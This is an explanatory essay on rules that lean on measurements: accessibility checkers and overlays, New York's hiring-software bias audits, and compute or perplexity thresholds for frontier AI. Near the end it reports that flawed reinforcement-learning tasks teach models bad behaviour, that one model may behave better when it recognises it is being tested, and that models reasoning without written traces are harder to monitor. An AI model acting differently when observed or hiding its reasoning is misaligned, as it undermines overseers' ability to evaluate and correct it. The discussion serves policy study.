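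The survey also shows why checkers are useful, since more than nine in ten of these home pages have faults that free software can find in seconds. At 56 errors a page, the million home pages contain about 56 million errors, too many for human auditors to look for. A checker can also trace many faults to one cause. If the same faulty menu appears on 95 pages, correcting the shared template fixes them all. Matuzović uses Lighthouse and axe regularly and calls automatic testing "just a first step".

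Website owners do not always fix the faults that a check finds. The British monitors sent each owner a report and normally allowed 12 weeks for repairs. After that, 59% had fixed the problems or had a short-term plan to do so. The monitors, who were outside the organisations, had read the results and were going to check again.

### Language models as testers

Newer AI models could test more of WCAG than these checkers do. A model that processes both images and text could detect that "image123" does not describe a flood map. It could also check whether a heading fits the text below it. An AI agent that operates a web browser could try to complete the tax form using only the keyboard, which is much closer to the legal question than inspecting the code.

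There is still little evidence on how reliably models do this. The task is difficult partly because the right description depends on why the picture is there. On a page about the city council, the description of a photograph of the mayor should give the mayor's name, but if the photograph is a link to the home page, a blind visitor mainly needs to know where the link goes. A model can guess a picture's purpose from the rest of the page, but finding out how often it is wrong would require comparing its guesses with the experience of disabled users.

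In April 2026, the US Department of Justice wrote in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) that generative AI does not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. A member of Congress had told the department that science and mathematics materials still needed human oversight. The department's statement about AI repair is weak evidence about AI testers, because it concerned repairing pages rather than testing them and was made to justify a delay. The department also noted that public bodies were using AI to produce large amounts of new content that might be inaccessible.

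### Compliance in 48 hours

An overlay is software sold as an automatic way to repair a website. The owner adds a short piece of code to the site, which loads the vendor's software on each visit. The software changes the page in the visitor's browser, for instance by adding missing descriptions, but leaves the original website as it was. It often also displays a menu for enlarging the text or changing the colours. An overlay can repair only the faults it detects, so it misses those that automatic checking misses, and a repair based on a guess can introduce new mistakes.

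The company accessiBe sold an overlay called accessWidget. Its advertising promised that any business could comply with the ADA and WCAG within 48 hours for $490 a year. According to Mondaq's *Federal Trade Commission Orders accessiBe to Pay $1M for Misleading Claims*, the company said installing one line of code would make a site compliant with 30% of WCAG's requirements. It advertised that its AI would handle much of the rest.

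In January 2025 the FTC filed a complaint against accessiBe, alleging that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The FTC said the overlay had in several cases failed to make basic parts of a website accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also accused accessiBe of presenting articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

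The final order, which the FTC announced that April, required accessiBe to pay $1 million, the price of about 2,000 yearly subscriptions. It prohibits the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website meet WCAG or keep it compliant over time, and from presenting paid opinions as independent. The order lasts 20 years, and accessiBe must report on its compliance every year.

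accessiBe may still sell the overlay, and the order does not decide whether any customer's website was lawful. The case rested on consumer protection law, which treated the businesses that bought the product as the people deceived. A blind person who could not use one of their websites got nothing from the settlement, except perhaps indirectly if the owner stopped relying on the overlay. Action against a vendor can still correct a false claim for every customer at once, which a lawsuit against a single website can't do.

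The company's marketing to public bodies has since become more careful. In an article on the government deadlines, accessiBe (2026) says the practical question is how to build a programme that meets the standard and can demonstrate that it does.

### Lawsuits against websites

Plaintiffs have sued scores of companies that had installed accessiBe's overlay, alleging that their sites were still inaccessible. The overlay gives these companies little protection, because a plaintiff can show that a screen reader fails at the checkout. In a 2021 settlement with LightHouse for the Blind, a San Francisco non-profit, the payroll company ADP agreed that overlays would not be enough to make its products accessible. Most accessibility lawsuits settle, so judges have had few chances to decide whether an overlay satisfies the ADA.

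Website owners faced 3,117 federal accessibility lawsuits in 2025, according to *ADA Website Accessibility* (Corbeels, 2026). The *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), from a commercial publisher, counts 160 for that month and reviews 92 of them. Of those reviewed, 96% alleged that a site did not work with screen readers, 97% came from repeat plaintiffs, and 34% came from a single law firm.

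Scanning software probably contributes to this pattern, because it lets a plaintiff or law firm find faults on many websites cheaply. Businesses complain that they pay to settle claims over trivial errors. But if most websites have barriers and few disabled people have the time to sue, those who do would likely sue many times. One blind customer may well have trouble with a hundred shops' websites. Nobody can tell from the number of filings how many of the barriers mattered.

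The Department of Justice has never adopted a technical standard for private websites. It began work on one in 2010 and withdrew the proposal in 2017. A business therefore can't point to a federal rule that makes meeting WCAG sufficient, let alone passing a scan. Results vary from court to court, and in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, Nakata (2026) found that the outcomes of three recent cases depended on where the plaintiff had filed.

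### What the Title II rule accepts as proof

State and local governments have a technical standard, although they don't have to meet it yet. The regulation in the Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024) requires their websites and apps to be "readily accessible to and usable by" disabled people and to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. In its explanation of the regulation, the Department of Justice (2024) says that meeting Level AA will generally be enough. The department thus replaced much of a legal standard with a rule, after inviting public comment.

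The regulation also applies the original standard in some cases where a site doesn't meet WCAG. A government may use a different design if it can show that the result is at least as accessible. It may also be excused for failing to meet WCAG if it can prove that the failure would not affect disabled people's ability to use the site with substantially equivalent speed, privacy, independence and ease. The department's example is text with a contrast ratio of 4.45 to 1 instead of the required 4.5 to 1. Few people would notice the difference, but a checker would correctly report a failure.

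Proving that a fault is harmless is deliberately hard. A government can't rely on the absence of complaints, or on a few disabled people who had no trouble. The exception does not apply if a WCAG failure makes a licence renewal form take much longer than it should for someone with limited use of their hands, even if that person eventually renews the licence.

The department added the exception partly because it accepted that automated checkers let anyone find technical failures that have not affected them and would not affect anybody else. It also considered and rejected requiring websites to meet a set percentage of WCAG. Software could easily have checked a percentage, but a site could meet 98% of WCAG and still prevent some people from reaching the payment button.

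If a scan correctly finds a WCAG failure, the government is in breach unless it can prove that the failure is harmless. A clean scan proves much less, because many of the criteria need a person to test them. In *State and Local Governments* (2025), its guidance for public bodies, the Department of Justice says that they can't use automated tools alone and should combine them with manual checks. The guidance is not legally binding and the department can withdraw it, but the advice follows from the rule, which requires governments to meet all the Level AA criteria, including those a machine can't test.

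Four days before larger governments were due to comply on 24 April 2026, the department postponed the deadline to 26 April 2027 for governments serving 50,000 people or more, and to 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts. It said it had overestimated the governments' staffing and the available technology. It estimated that the first year of compliance would cost all covered governments about $16.9 billion in total, which helps explain why a cheap automatic repair would appeal to them.

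An education association warned that the original deadlines could push schools into "procedural box-checking" instead of lasting improvements. Accessibility organisations replied that many colleges had already made real progress and that a delay would penalise them. Both could be right, since a deadline can lead one school district to run hurried scans and another to make proper repairs.

The department also objected to how its own rule refers to WCAG. The rule adopts the fixed text of 2018, but that text links to explanatory pages that W3C can change at any time. The department now argues that these pages alter what the rule requires, without the public process needed to change a regulation. Bamberger made a similar complaint about the private programmers who interpret banking rules. The complaint applies more strongly to the makers of checkers, who can add or remove a test without consulting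 anyone.

On 27 May 2026, opponents sued to stop the delay, according to *Now There's a Lawsuit* (2026) by the disability rights lawyer Lainey Feingold. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses and small governments within the federal government, supports the delay and wants the department to withdraw the whole rule. The department says it may propose changes to the rule's substance. In early November, Sims (2026) still treated the extended deadlines as current in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*. The older duty to provide equal access applies now, whatever happens to the rule, but no technical standard defines it.

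### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act covers many private businesses, including online shops and banks. It took effect across the EU on 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026). The Act requires websites to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are the four principles of WCAG, and leaves the technical detail to standards. According to HTTP Archive (2025), websites have to meet EN 301 549, a European standard that refers to WCAG.

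Under the Act, a service is presumed to conform if it meets a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal for this purpose. Running a checker does not establish that the service meets the standard. Service providers must also explain publicly how their service meets the accessibility requirements. A shop could fill that explanation with scan results, and its value would then depend on whether the national authority also tries to buy something from the shop with a screen reader.

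## Bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an outside auditor measure how it treats men, women and different racial groups. The law requires someone to measure the AI system itself, as many proposed rules for advanced AI would, whereas disability law doesn't require website owners to run a checker. The city took its measurement from a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, when most hiring tests were on paper.

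### Disparate impact

Title VII bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban can apply even when an employer has no discriminatory motive. The company had required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants more often, and neither had much to do with job performance. Lawyers say a practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others.

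The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

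Suppose a warehouse makes applicants lift 40 kg, and far fewer women than men pass. If the staff lift 40 kg boxes all day, the employer has a good defence to a discrimination claim. If the boxes weigh 20 kg, the employer may lose, because it could use a 20 kg test and still hire workers who are just as capable.

Title VII doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", so courts have to judge each case. A statistic can help show that a hiring practice has a disparate impact, but it can't settle whether the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

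### Four-fifths of the highest rate

The 1978 guidelines came from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). An investigator with a heavy caseload can check this in seconds. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's (0.35 ÷ 0.50), and an agency may take a closer look.

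The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, as two invented employers show.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Selected from group B | 410 of 5,000 (8.2%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Ratio | 0.82 (passes) | 0.67 (fails) |
| Could chance explain the gap? | Very unlikely | Easily |

To see whether chance could explain the large employer's gap, a statistician divides it by the typical size of a chance gap, using the overall selection rate of 9.1%:

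z = (0.100 − 0.082) ÷ √(0.091 × 0.909 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) ≈ 3.1

If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this wide would appear less than once in 500 tries. Group B would have needed another 90 selections to match group A. The small employer failed even though its 3–2 split was the most equal way to choose five people from two groups of ten.

Under the guidelines, a difference in selection rates that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger difference might not count if it is based on small numbers.

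The ratio also depends on whether it compares pass rates or rejection rates. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well above the common 0.8 threshold, but the second group is five times as likely to be rejected.

### How software libraries adopted the ratio

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists turned the rule of thumb into a definition. In an influential 2015 paper, a set of decisions "has disparate impact" if the ratio is 0.8 or less. The guidelines treated a low ratio as evidence, and only in employment, whereas the new definition made it conclusive for any yes-or-no decision. The definition also compared each minority with the majority instead of with the most successful group, so it can't flag a tool that puts the majority at a disadvantage.

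Programmers then built the ratio into software libraries for testing whether AI systems are fair. Of the seven products that Watkins and colleagues examined, six suggested the 80% threshold. Audit-AI described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas also applied it to other measures, including false positive rates. IBM's toolkit used it in a tutorial on medical spending. Two of the products were for finance, where different discrimination laws apply. The seventh product, Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggested no threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and, finding none, copied the 80% threshold from IBM.

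This drift has occurred among programmers, and courts have mostly not followed. Watkins and colleagues say that judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and that the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. They go too far in calling it irrelevant. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. Minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and the Court noted that this was well below the 80% mark. But it treated the disparity as only the first step of a claim. The city had thrown out the results for fear of being sued, denying promotions to firefighters who had earned them. The Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a lawsuit over the exam.

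The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, relied partly on *Ricci* in June 2026 when it declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It argued that they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. This argument has some merit, since an employer judged on a ratio can improve it by changing who gets selected while keeping a bad test. But the Office would also weaken the second step by requiring employers to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Courts don't have to agree with the Office, and a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims.

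The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The ratio would remain in the software libraries and in New York's law, whose implementing rules cite the guidelines as the model for their calculations.

### An audit with no pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. These candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

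If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group rate to get an "impact ratio". If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

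An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's sample audits, an employer scores candidates for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The audit doesn't have to cover whether "culture fit" is relevant to the job, or whether another tool would work as well with less disparate impact. In the other sample, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, but the group has only 17 members, and selecting one more of them would have raised the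 ratio to 0.90.

The rules leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not specify how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their company built to automate this work, and they warn of weaknesses in the law's metrics and data requirements.

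### Who decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection turned that legal standard into a fairly narrow rule. An employer is covered if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If the software's score and a manager's rating each count for 50%, the law doesn't apply.

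Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software, and they don't have to publish that decision. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, says employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant part. Outsiders can't easily check whether they do. If software ranks 500 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the recruiter may believe that human judgement decides who is hired, even though the ranking has already eliminated 480 people.

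For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the employers without audits were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software isn't covered, or might be ignoring its duty. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

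### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

*Null Compliance* found that 96% of the ratios it collected were above 0.8. This seems more favorable than the previous result, but the two are compatible. A full audit contains 23 ratios, three of which are 1.00 by definition because they belong to the highest group in each comparison. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits (1 − 0.96²⁰) would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will reflect real bias, and others will result from tiny groups, like the 17 women in the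 city's example.

Missing data make the ratios even less certain. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.27.

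On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so groups' scores would differ only by chance, whatever the hiring tool did. Audits that use real records can pool data from many employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the company that had posted the audit. A tool might treat groups equally across a pool of 50 employers but very unequally at the one with the strictest cut-off score.

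The law sets no pass mark, but some auditors and vendors have supplied one. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias. Early news coverage also wrongly told readers that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist. Two of the study's researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the figures.

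### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. State auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

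The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore miss the employers that disclose the least.

The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI Consulting sells these bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from a department with more money and staff. But the department enforces many other consumer and labour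 laws, so tougher enforcement overall may not extend to hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

By contrast, since January 2026 Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An Illinois employer is therefore responsible for the discrimination itself, whether or not anyone has calculated a ratio.

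### Is a published number better than none?

Defenders of Local Law 144 can reply that outsiders had almost no figures on hiring software before 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as one of the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of algorithms. Researchers could criticise the audits only because employers had to publish them. A ratio of 0.6 might also give a rejected applicant or a regulator a reason to investigate, and the law preserves applicants' right to sue. The lack of a pass mark helps applicants who sue, because a ratio of 0.95 gives an employer no safe harbour from a discrimination claim.

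The reply is strongest for researchers and regulators, who can compare many audits and allow for their gaps, and much weaker for a job applicant looking at one employer's page. The applicant may find a ratio calculated from other companies' data, or from synthetic data, next to a statement that the tool has passed. If that persuades an applicant with a good claim not to pursue it, the applicant would have been better off seeing no ratio at all.

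The published figures are also likely to make the industry look fairer than it is. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so the employers with the worst results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. If they are wrong, each day's use of an unaudited tool is a separate violation, with a maximum fine of $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one, so a year of daily use could cost up to $546,500. But as of their 2025 paper, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

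Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the regulator, which would publish them in one place. That would make the existing audits easier to find, but it wouldn't explain why others are missing. To find out, the city would have to require every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or its reasons for thinking the law doesn't apply.

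## Compute and perplexity as measures of dangerous AI

New York leaves employers to decide whether its hiring law covers them. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) only to those with "systemic risk", and EU lawmakers supplied a number for identifying those models.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

Under the Act, systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a legal standard, and a moving one, since the bar rises whenever somebody releases a better model. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for judging individual models:

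- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
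- the number of registered end users.

The Act creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Test results showing that the model is far behind the best ones would be natural evidence. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

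The Commission can also apply the Annex XIII criteria to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The law therefore has a way to correct both kinds of error, but it will probably work better for harmless models that cross the threshold, because their providers have the evidence and a strong motive to present it. The provider of a dangerous model just under the threshold also has the evidence but little reason to volunteer it, so the Commission or the panel has to notice the danger itself.

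The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In its July 2025 guidelines, it kept the figure at 10²⁵ and asked providers to estimate their total compute before starting a large training run. That November, it proposed amendments to the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, but did not propose changing the threshold.

### Counting the operations

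Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about twice that much work to adjust the parameters afterwards. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two models that Meta released in 2024 fall on opposite sides of the line.

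| | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The larger model used almost four times the threshold amount of compute, and the smaller one used 63% of it. Meta would have had to train the smaller model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 24 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

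An inspector can check the estimate against the hardware. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and pass 10²⁵ operations after about 18 days. If the total from the company's formula is far from what its electricity bill implies, somebody has made a mistake or is hiding something.

The main argument for counting operations is that a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Counting also avoids arguments about what "capable" means. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the measure suited regulators because training at scale needs scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and because the amount of computation roughly predicted what the finished model could do.

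### What the count leaves out

That prediction worked best while progress came mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used ten times more pretraining computation than its predecessors and was then quietly retired. Developers had shifted to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving maths problems or writing code and is rewarded when it succeeds. The AI Act's recitals count computation that improves a model before its release, which would include reinforcement learning. But the six-operations formula covers only ordinary training on text, and an operation of reinforcement learning may not add the same capability as one in pretraining.

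Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", causes a different problem. By the formula, a hypothetical student with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would require 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Under the recitals, compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts. If a 405-billion-parameter teacher generated a trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, it would add 8.1 × 10²³ operations. The total would still be only 15% of the threshold, even though the student was trained on the outputs of a model well above it.

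The count also omits the computation done when a model is used. A model that tries a problem a thousand times and submits its best attempt can do things it can't do in one attempt, but its training total is the same.

Better algorithms make the threshold less effective even for ordinary training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains that they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 10²⁴ two years later, which would fall below the threshold.

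Figures from Anthropic suggest that this problem is already serious. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ to define the models they cover, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. That would help for a while, but the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10²⁶.

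A fixed compute threshold also covers new models that are less capable than the ones it was meant for. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best models available in 2024 but is now far from the best, so a new model like it would exceed the EU's threshold without matching "the most advanced" models. Its provider would have to use the rebuttal procedure or accept duties written for more capable systems.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

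In late 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the result of pretraining instead of the effort. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

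Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose a passage has three words, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiply the probabilities, take the cube root because there are three words, and invert the result:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, and lower is better for both.

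Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data. On this view, perplexity tracks the underlying ability, and other methods put that ability to use. Perplexity also has practical advantages over a benchmark, since developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and it stays informative after models answer every question correctly. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. It says the improvements brought fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and later results on open mathematical problems.

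Scores from different companies are hard to compare. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, points out that they depend on the training data and on how a model splits text into tokens. If another model gave the passage in the example above the same probability, 1/64, but split it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 64^(1/6) = 2 instead of 4, even though its prediction was equally good. Measuring per character would fix this problem. Scores also depend on the test text. OpenAI tested on its own private code, and Anthropic used its own data and units, so Anthropic's score of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 does not show that it predicts better than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.761.

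The meaning of the score can change even within one company. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Scores on a broad capability index sped up much less, so a drop of 0.01 in 2026 may not represent the same gain in capability as it did in 2023. The test set was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement.

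### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own scores in return. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One problem with this measure is that it ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models show how much that matters. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best public models now score between 175 and 180.

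| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. A limit on pretraining computation would have had the same fault, because GPT-4.5 was the model whose pretraining computation had increased tenfold.

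Kaplan also invokes Goodhart's law. A company could make its loss look worse by changing how it finishes pretraining or by training partly for some other objective, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks this wouldn't necessarily weaken the finished model. Customers don't buy pretraining loss, so a bad score does the company almost no commercial harm. But a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to look worse on a capability index.

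*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) had given an extreme example two days earlier. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because giving one correct word a probability of zero makes the product of all the probabilities zero. An auditor would spot that trick, but a subtler version might give 1% of the correct tokens a probability of one in a million. If OpenAI's scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, this would add about 0.13 to the log-perplexity, more than the whole improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

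The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Companies would take smaller pretrained models and apply more reinforcement learning, which can teach bad behaviour when a task rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has linked flawed ones to some recent incidents. Kaplan also compares four Claude models that went through the same later stages of training. In automated audits, the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

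That comparison is weak support for the objection. It covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. There is also evidence against the objection. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI models used as monitors to improve too.

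### Is an incomplete limit better than none?

Pachocki had already conceded some of this. The original post acknowledged the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of progress outside pretraining, and it proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" rather than perplexity alone. Kaplan's first objection therefore applies more to a simplified version of the proposal than to Pachocki's own.

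Larsen and colleagues defend even the simple version. They think a limit that misses reinforcement learning is incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could amend the standard when somebody games it. They also think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. A company could then use all those methods at once and catch up quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit was relaxed, so they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

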